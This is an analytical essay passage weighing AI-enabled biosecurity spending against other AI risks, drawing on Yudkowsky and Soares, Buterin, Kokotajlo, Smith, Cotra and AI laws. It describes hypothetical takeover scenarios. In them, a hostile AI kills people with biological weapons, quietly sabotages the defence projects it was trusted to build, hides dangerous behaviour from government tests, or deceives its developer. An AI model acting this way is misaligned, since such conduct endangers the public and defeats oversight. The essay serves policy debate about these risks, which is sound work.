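The $2 billion example compared spending with doing nothing, but governments and donors have many possible responses to AI, and a programme that is worth its cost may still not be the one to do first. People who agree that vaccines save lives disagree about how much priority biosecurity should get. Some think AI systems themselves are the main danger, and some doubt that terrorists will manage a biological attack with or without AI. Noah Smith, the economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks nothing is more urgent than biosecurity. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, ranks it far below AI overall but still wants some people to switch to biosecurity.

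### Loss of control as the larger danger

People who put loss of control first argue that biosecurity spending would leave the greatest danger almost untouched. In their view, the worst outcome would come from an AI system that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with human ones. Vaccines, respirators and DNA screening don't change what such a system aims at or how soon a company builds it. These people also expect the system to have so many ways to attack that blocking one would barely slow it down.

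Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an American research institute, want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider what would happen if every country made DNA suppliers screen their orders. They accept that this would make the world a little safer, but say that a laboratory might still fill a suspicious order for a high enough price, a list of known viruses would miss a new one, and a clever AI might get past a more intelligent check. They argue that even perfect screening wouldn't help in the long run, because the AI could start a religion, buy robots to run a secret laboratory or use a method nobody has thought of. They conclude that people can realistically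 stop a rogue superintelligence only before someone creates it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hardening the world could not replace stopping AI development. This is not an argument against vaccines as protection from terrorists or natural disease. A reader could accept all of it and still want a larger stockpile, though not as the centre of an AI policy.

David Manheim, who told Transformer that most useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI, gives a reason to expect so many routes of attack. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, he compares the two dangers' "attack surfaces", the points at which each can do harm. A pathogen has to infect a body, and bodies change little, have evolved defences and are the subject of huge research efforts. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts and governments as well as bodies, and few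 of these have proved robust against attack.

Manheim also contrasts the two fields' institutions. Biology has a treaty against biological weapons, official bodies that receive disease reports and standards for handling pathogens, while AI had almost nothing comparable when he wrote. His description of AI is now out of date. Three American states have since passed laws on AI developers, and the extra £120 million that Britain promised its AI Security Institute in October 2026 exceeds the "few tens of millions of dollars" a year that he thought the whole field received. His contrast between attack surfaces has held up better.

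Manheim criticizes careless comparisons but doesn't argue that biosecurity deserves less money. One commenter objected that a comparison can only be good or bad for making a particular point, which seems right. COVID-19 is a good example of why people should act early when something grows exponentially, as Manheim accepts, but it is a poor guide to whether stockpiles and protective equipment could make people safe from AI.

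### Biodefense against a hostile AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a hostile AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defences already under development make such a complete victory unlikely. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a further factor of 3, and modestly boosting people's immune defences by a further factor of 1.5.

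Multiplied together, these factors cut transmission 18-fold. If each person with a disease like measles would otherwise infect 15 others, that number would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. These factors are invented, and they are optimistic. The three partial measures in the earlier example, whose figures were also invented, cut transmission only about threefold.

Buterin expects such a war to harm people, but he thinks a high probability of failure could deter an AI in a powerful position from attacking, because it would have a lot to lose if the attack partly failed. This applies the Belfer Center's idea of deterrence by resilience to an AI. It might work better on a calculating AI than on a zealot who welcomes death, but only if the AI would lose more by failing than by waiting.

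Buterin also sets three conditions for the defences to work: the AI must not control the people or systems that run local security, must not be able to disable the defences by hacking them, and must not have persuaded everyone that defences are unnecessary. He calls his arguments speculative. He still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, make AI companies more transparent and continue research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend.

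Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the defences. In his scenario, the leading AIs are all hostile, but the company and government relying on them trust them. If asked to design virus detectors, such an AI could run several impressive projects and quietly fail at the ones that might stop it. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same problem in the discussion and added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people can describe.

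Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, was more hopeful. He suggested that staff could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that employees wouldn't be able to tell a hostile AI from one that was behaving reasonably but not quite as they would like, and that some would suspect it, but too few to get the company to act.

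Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences in time. He pointed out that even after COVID-19, governments had neither stopped laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous nor invested heavily in rapid defences. The American government has since released a policy to end such research, according to Homeland Security Newswire, but it took years. Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence.

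His objection is strongest against advanced defences that don't exist yet, such as the wearable machine Buterin imagines, which would make and inject treatments. A rubber respirator in a warehouse contains no software, and engineers can design it today without help from an AI they may later distrust. So the case for biodefense as protection against a hostile AI is strongest for simple equipment that countries buy early.

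This still leaves the other routes. A calculation with invented figures shows how much they matter. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a hostile AI takes over, that a biological attack would be its best method in a fifth of those cases, and that defences would defeat half of the biological attacks. If the AI had no good alternative, they would lower the chance of a takeover by 2.5 percentage points:

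25% × 1/5 × 1/2 = 2.5 percentage points

If the AI could switch to another method and succeed nine times out of ten, the gain would shrink to 0.25 points. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of a successful switch close to 100%, leaving almost no gain. Buterin thinks defenders can also guard against the other methods, especially by improving computer security. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable the AI would be relative to the rest of the world, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

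The speed of AI progress also affects biological risk directly. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to people who want to build superintelligence quickly so that it can protect humanity from engineered plagues. It argues that nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that scientists might learn how within a hundred years. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, that knowledge could exist by 2036. Chatbot refusals wouldn't prevent this, because the knowledge would come from ordinary research. Governments would also have much less time to prepare.

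On this view, slowing AI is itself a biosecurity measure. Commenters replied that the essay assumes AI will speed up dangerous research without also speeding up the work of controlling it. One suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defence, rather than only choosing how fast it develops. Another suspected that people make such arguments to get AI banned, which may be true of some but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The essay is convincing about preparation time, since factories, stockpiles and filters take years to put in place however capable the models are. Someone who accepts its argument has a reason to want both slower AI and more biosecurity spending.

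### The threat as overstated

A second group considers AI-enabled bioterrorism too unlikely to deserve a special place in policy. They argue that attacks have been extremely rare, that a contagious weapon is of little use for most political aims, and that AI helps least with the hardest steps. Olvera heard much of this from laboratory practitioners. The group concludes that governments should prepare for natural pandemics and leave AI out of biosecurity policy.

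Mauroni puts this most bluntly, challenging readers to name one existing terrorist group with such ambitions. He also relies on a 2005 study in which Milton Leitenberg argued that research on bioterrorism used spurious statistics and greatly exaggerated both the consequences and the ease of an attack. He favours gathering intelligence on hostile states and groups, and setting standard security rules for laboratories, over trying to regulate AI data centres.

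His challenge is fair. No current group is publicly known to be close to a contagious weapon, and none of the five cases Anthropic described in 2026 was terrorism. But Aum Shinrikyo had such ambitions, and police and intelligence agencies outside Japan paid it little attention before its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. A policy of waiting until such a group is identified depends on someone noticing it in time.

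The best reply is that defences take a long time to build. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Jeff Coller accepts that the programme he wants might go unused for decades. He compares it to national defence, where countries pay for forces they hope never to use, and thinks only a law would keep it funded from one president to the next. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's work on AI and security, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or who will try to exploit them first, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". An expert interviewed by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2026 also thought attackers still faced many hurdles, but expected the risk to be much higher within a year if nobody intervened.

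Waiting is more dangerous if the risk is rising. Suppose a defence takes five years to build and a government delays for three years to gather better evidence, leaving the country unprotected in years five, six and seven. If the annual chance of a major attack stays at 0.2%, the total chance over those three years is about 0.6%. If it starts at 0.2% and doubles every two years, the total is about 5%. The doubling is invented, but forecasters' record gives some reason to worry about it. Most of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, although a model had already done so.

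The same reasoning could justify spending almost any sum against almost any future danger. It is strongest for defences that would also help in a natural pandemic, such as surveillance, vaccine factories and respirators, and Mauroni should have little objection to most of these. The disagreement is about measures that only a deliberate attack would justify. Some are expensive, such as stockpiling drugs against agents that don't spread. Others, such as DNA screening and tests of AI models, are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely.

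### Biosecurity as the most pressing issue

In December 2026 Smith made the opposite claim in Noahpinion, calling AI biosecurity "the most pressing and important issue facing our species right now". He argues that the human body, like a computer, has weaknesses an attacker can exploit, but that while programmers can rewrite faulty code, nobody can redesign the body to keep out every pathogen. He adds that many people would be willing to ask an AI for a deadly virus, and that AI keeps gaining abilities sooner than experts expect.

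Smith illustrates the last point with an example from mathematics. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted that AI would take until about 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI proved it within weeks. Smith concludes that governments should plan for what AI will be able to do by the time a full system of defence is ready, not for what it can do now.

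He admits that biology is different, because an AI can check a proof by reasoning alone but needs experiments to find out whether a virus works. He gives two reasons why this may not protect us for long. Existing data may hold more than people have extracted, since no human can read and combine the whole literature, and better simulations could replace some experiments. He imagines simulations that raise a design's chance of success a hundred-thousandfold, from 0.000001% to 0.1%. Those figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that simulation could do this for a human pandemic.

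Smith proposes six layers of defence:

- control and monitor all machines capable of advanced DNA synthesis
- use AI to monitor biology laboratories worldwide, including every order they receive
- build early-warning systems for pathogens in air and water
- develop protections that aren't medicines, such as sterilising indoor air
- study how to strengthen the human body against new kinds of threat
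- set up rapid-response teams to develop and distribute vaccines and drugs

The first two items would stop an attack and the other four would limit one. Smith includes both kinds because he doesn't believe treatment alone could be enough, and he cites Esvelt's argument about vaccines in support. Most of the list overlaps with RAND's measures and existing programmes, but the second item goes much further. Smith wants the American government and the big AI companies to monitor laboratories worldwide without relying on China, which would be difficult in countries that refuse.

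Buterin distrusts such central systems because a powerful AI could take them over. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", so he favours clean air and local detection over worldwide surveillance. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. Both have a point, and the choice depends on cost. Filters in public buildings are affordable and also prevent ordinary illness, but it isn't possible to protect everyone all the time, so some searching for attackers will still be necessary.

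Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, is more optimistic than Smith about defence. He told 80,000 Hours that an attack could cost thousands of times less than the vaccines against it, but that a city willing to pay could still protect most of its people. His plan combines protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. The first three are mainly meant to keep society running until the countermeasures are ready. If he is right, it matters less that the body will always be vulnerable to infection, because people can avoid exposure to the pathogen.

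Even if Smith is right about biology, putting it first also requires that AI's other dangers be less likely, less severe or further off. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, and fast AI progress supports their worry at least as much as Smith's. The surprise over the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI systems may become capable of escaping control, as well as good at biology, sooner than experts expect. Smith's argument supports acting quickly more than it supports ranking biology above other AI risks.

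It does appeal to people who don't share Smith's view of the threat. He describes a long discussion with Ramez Naam, a futurist who thinks even AI couldn't create viruses that could end civilisation. Smith's arguments about the danger didn't change Naam's mind, and Naam began to agree with him only when they turned to remedies.

### Total and marginal value

Cotra separates the size of a problem from how much good one more person could do by working on it. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), she puts existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin, at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. Yet she bets that a number of people with general skills should move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She has in mind good managers, writers and organisers, and engineers who would enjoy solving concrete problems. She argues that biosecurity is more neglected and has more straightforward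 work to do, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air.

Snyder-Beattie, Cotra's colleague when she wrote, had used similar figures. He told 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the very worst biological disasters. Even if AI carries a 30% risk and biology 1% to 3%, he said, the shortage of people working on biology and the availability of useful work there could outweigh the difference. Cotra largely took the biological estimate from him, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

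Total value is the benefit of solving a whole problem. Marginal value is the benefit of adding the next person or the next pound, given what others are already doing. A problem can rank high on one measure and low on the other because early recruits usually take the most useful jobs. A common simplification is that every doubling of the workforce removes the same share of a risk. The value of the next person is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it.

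The table applies this to the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biology. It uses 100 people for biology, the upper end of Snyder-Beattie's estimate. For AI it uses 2,500, because Manheim thought no more than a few thousand people worked on AI risks.

| Situation | People on AI | People on biology | AI risk per person | Biological risk per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2,500 | 100 | 0.0100% | 0.0200% |
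| After 93 people move | 2,407 | 193 | 0.0104% | 0.0104% |
| Only 1,000 people on AI | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0250% | 0.0200% |

At the starting point, one more person does twice as much good in biology as in AI, although the risk from AI is more than 12 times as large. After 93 people have moved from AI to biology, biology no longer has this advantage. About 93% of the combined workforce would still be working on AI, so Cotra can consistently say that AI is much more important and that some people should move from it to biology. In the last row, where only 1,000 people work on AI, nobody should move.

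The result depends heavily on the inputs. With the values in Cotra's ranges that most favour AI, 30% for AI and 1% for biology, people should move from AI to biology only if more than 3,000 already work on AI. With 20% and 3%, the threshold falls to about 670. The headcounts are old and rough, and Manheim's covers a wider range of AI risks than the comparison needs, which makes AI look more crowded. The calculation also assumes that an extra person is equally productive in either field. Cotra thinks useful work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research, which would favour biology further.

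Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked whether the 1–3% included biological disasters involving AI. Cotra guessed that it covered people who use AI to make deadlier weapons, or who release something dangerous by accident, but not a hostile AI that uses a biological weapon to take over. Since biodefense could also help against such an AI, she thought the comparison understated its importance, but not by much, because biology is only one route to a takeover. In the invented calculation about a hostile AI, the extra benefit was between 0.25 and 2.5 percentage points, depending on how easily the AI could switch methods. The case for biosecurity would roughly double at the upper figure and hardly change at the lower one.

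Lifland also objected that comparing extinction risks ignores how AI could shape the future if people survive. Cotra accepted this as a reason for some people to keep working on AI. But she thought most of the generalists she was addressing worked on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which could fairly be compared directly with biosecurity.

The philosopher David Thorstad questioned the biological figure. He saw little evidence that biology threatens human survival, and said that when he pressed people for a mechanism, their answers were not very plausible. Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that a release would have more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic, but probably not more than 80%. Nobody has made such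 bacteria, so the example offers a mechanism but little evidence of how likely it is. An estimate of 1–3% remains one informed person's judgement.

Mirror life also shows that a large risk can sometimes be reduced cheaply. Scientists, including most of those who had once wanted to make mirror bacteria, agreed that nobody should, and Snyder-Beattie thinks this cut the danger by a factor of two to four. He used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% to 2%, and now puts it at perhaps 0.25%. These figures are guesses by someone whose organisation supports the work. Still, having a few dozen researchers set a rule for their own field costs almost nothing compared with a vaccine programme, and people who call a field neglected mean that it still has opportunities like this.

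### Neglect in public budgets

Cotra's advice doesn't transfer directly to governments, because the shortage she describes is among people and donors who focus on the worst disasters. The US federal government spends far more on biosecurity than on AI safety. BARDA, Project BioShield and the national stockpile together receive about 300 times what experts recommended for NIST's AI safety work. A finance minister deciding which field needs money may therefore reach a different conclusion from a young engineer deciding where to work.

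Shortages also vary within biosecurity. Governments already pay for stockpiled vaccines, but few have bought respirators for all their essential workers. An extra $100 million might therefore do more if spent on protective equipment than if added to an existing vaccine contract. The same reasoning favours small increases in spending on model testing. A government should choose its next purchase based on what its present budget leaves out, and ranking whole fields does little to identify those gaps.

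Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". By resilience they mean society's ability to withstand every kind of harm from AI, so biosecurity is one example among several. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly that happens.

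Their view supports including biosecurity in AI policy, even for people who don't think biology is the greatest danger. If AI spreads through society slowly, governments have time to strengthen hospitals and laboratories as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that premise, because a superintelligence that could act without people's cooperation wouldn't have to wait for institutions to adapt. The two sides therefore disagree less about the value of vaccines than about whether such measures will have time to work.

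In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that policies for the most advanced AI concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and restricting their use, and do little to organise a response if prevention fails. Mengesha attributes the neglect to underinvestment, because a few organisations bear the costs of a better response while the benefits are spread across society. Borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent forums for coordination.

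This is the economic argument for public spending on surveillance, applied to AI incidents of all kinds. But biology is unusual because governments have paid for responses to disease for decades. They mostly lack an arrangement for getting an AI company's knowledge of a possible attack to the health agencies that would deal with it. A bigger vaccine budget wouldn't create one, and setting one up would take staff and agreed procedures more than large sums of money.

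### What laws on AI developers do

Critics of biosecurity spending sometimes worry that it lets governments appear to act on AI without regulating AI companies. Whether this matters depends on what rules for developers would achieve that vaccines can't.

The American examples are state laws. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, so publicity may influence a company more than the fine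 does.

Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026 that will make it the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Britain contributes mainly by testing models. The extra £120 million will go to its AI Security Institute, which Reid describes as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. That is about $160 million, or 16 times the yearly sum recommended for NIST, though the money may be spread over several years.

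| Measure | Against a terrorist with AI's help | Against loss of control | In a natural pandemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines, surveillance and respirators | Reduce deaths after a release | Close one possible route | Very useful |
| Published safety frameworks | Show what safeguards a company promises | Show how a company plans to keep control | No use |
| Incident reports | Alert officials to failed safeguards | Alert officials to dangerous behaviour, if the company notices it | No use |
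| Independent audits | Give outsiders a check on the company | Give outsiders a check on the company | No use |
| Government testing of models | Shows which models could help an attacker | May reveal dangerous behaviour, unless the model recognises the test | No use |

Stockpiles are used to treat patients and audits to check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so neither group of measures can replace the other. Of all these measures, only the rules and tests give officials information about the AI systems, so someone who fears loss of control has good reason to object if biosecurity spending displaces them.

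Even so, these laws fall far short of what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours doesn't change a model's aims or slow down the next model. The laws could help indirectly if an incident persuaded a government to act or a critical audit embarrassed a company into delaying a release. But by the standard that makes vaccines peripheral, most existing AI law is fairly peripheral too. The objection supports stopping or slowing AI development, not moving money from health agencies to auditors.

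### Whether biosecurity spending displaces those laws

Biosecurity spending can displace AI regulation only if the two compete for something, and they probably don't compete for money. If a state requires companies to publish frameworks and submit to audits, the companies bear most of the cost, so a vaccine contract doesn't use up funds the state would need to pass such a law. Legislators' time and attention are scarcer, and so is their willingness to confront an industry that is offering to help.

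There is no direct evidence that biosecurity spending has displaced scrutiny of AI companies, and the clearest case of joint funding suggests the opposite. Eastern Eye reports that Britain announced £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute in the same package. A government using biosecurity to avoid scrutinising AI companies would be unlikely to expand the agency that tests their models.

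However, the British example tests only part of the worry. The measures Eastern Eye lists are all spending, and none gives AI companies a new legal duty. The AI Biosecurity Lab's mission, as reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, likewise involves detection and treatment, not rules for developers. The spending package can't show whether ministers preferred paying for research to regulating firms they hope to attract, or simply dealt with regulation separately.

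American experience is also a weak test. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while Congress kept biosecurity funding roughly level, so the spending didn't prevent state action. But state legislators don't set the federal health budget, and we can infer little from their laws about what Congress would have done if that budget had been smaller. The administration's attempt to cut the health agencies and NIST together doesn't suggest a trade-off either.

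People who campaign for biosecurity mostly ask for both defences against disease and oversight of technology. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, according to the Atlantic Council's summary, wants investment in surveillance and medicines alongside the evaluation of AI models and safeguards. Coller supports the Senate's DNA screening bill but also proposes a permanent vaccine programme, because screening "would have to fail only once". Buterin supports both clean air and company transparency. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), written by people who disagree about how fast AI will change the world, supports transparency for developers and independent audits. But politicians can adopt the popular part of a proposal and ignore the rest.

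The companies have more of an incentive to make that happen. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that no company can deal with such dangers alone and that "we will need a society-wide response to things like novel bio threats". He is right about the facts, since one developer's safeguards do nothing about a rival's open model and no AI company can run a national vaccination programme. But someone could use the same words to argue that society should bear the cost while developers carry on as before. Altman doesn't argue that here, and he signed the letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, though that duty would fall on another industry.

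Good evidence of displacement would be, for example, a lawmaker citing biosecurity funding as a reason to drop an audit requirement, lobbying records showing that a company offered support for a laboratory in return for weaker rules, or a government abandoning a planned law soon after accepting such support. No such case is publicly known, but this is only moderately reassuring because such deals are easy to hide. The company credits for Britain's lab are a reason to watch what those companies later say about regulation there.

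Biological risk may also have strengthened the case for rules on AI. It is easier to explain to a legislator than the risk of a machine with unintended aims, and it was a main reason for the stronger safeguards that Anthropic introduced in 2025. But rules and tests designed around biology may not adequately cover loss of control. A chatbot that refuses every question about viruses could still deceive its developer. If biosecurity crowds out work on the other dangers of AI, this may happen within testing programmes, where the same small teams have to choose which dangers to examine, rather than through competition with vaccines for funding.
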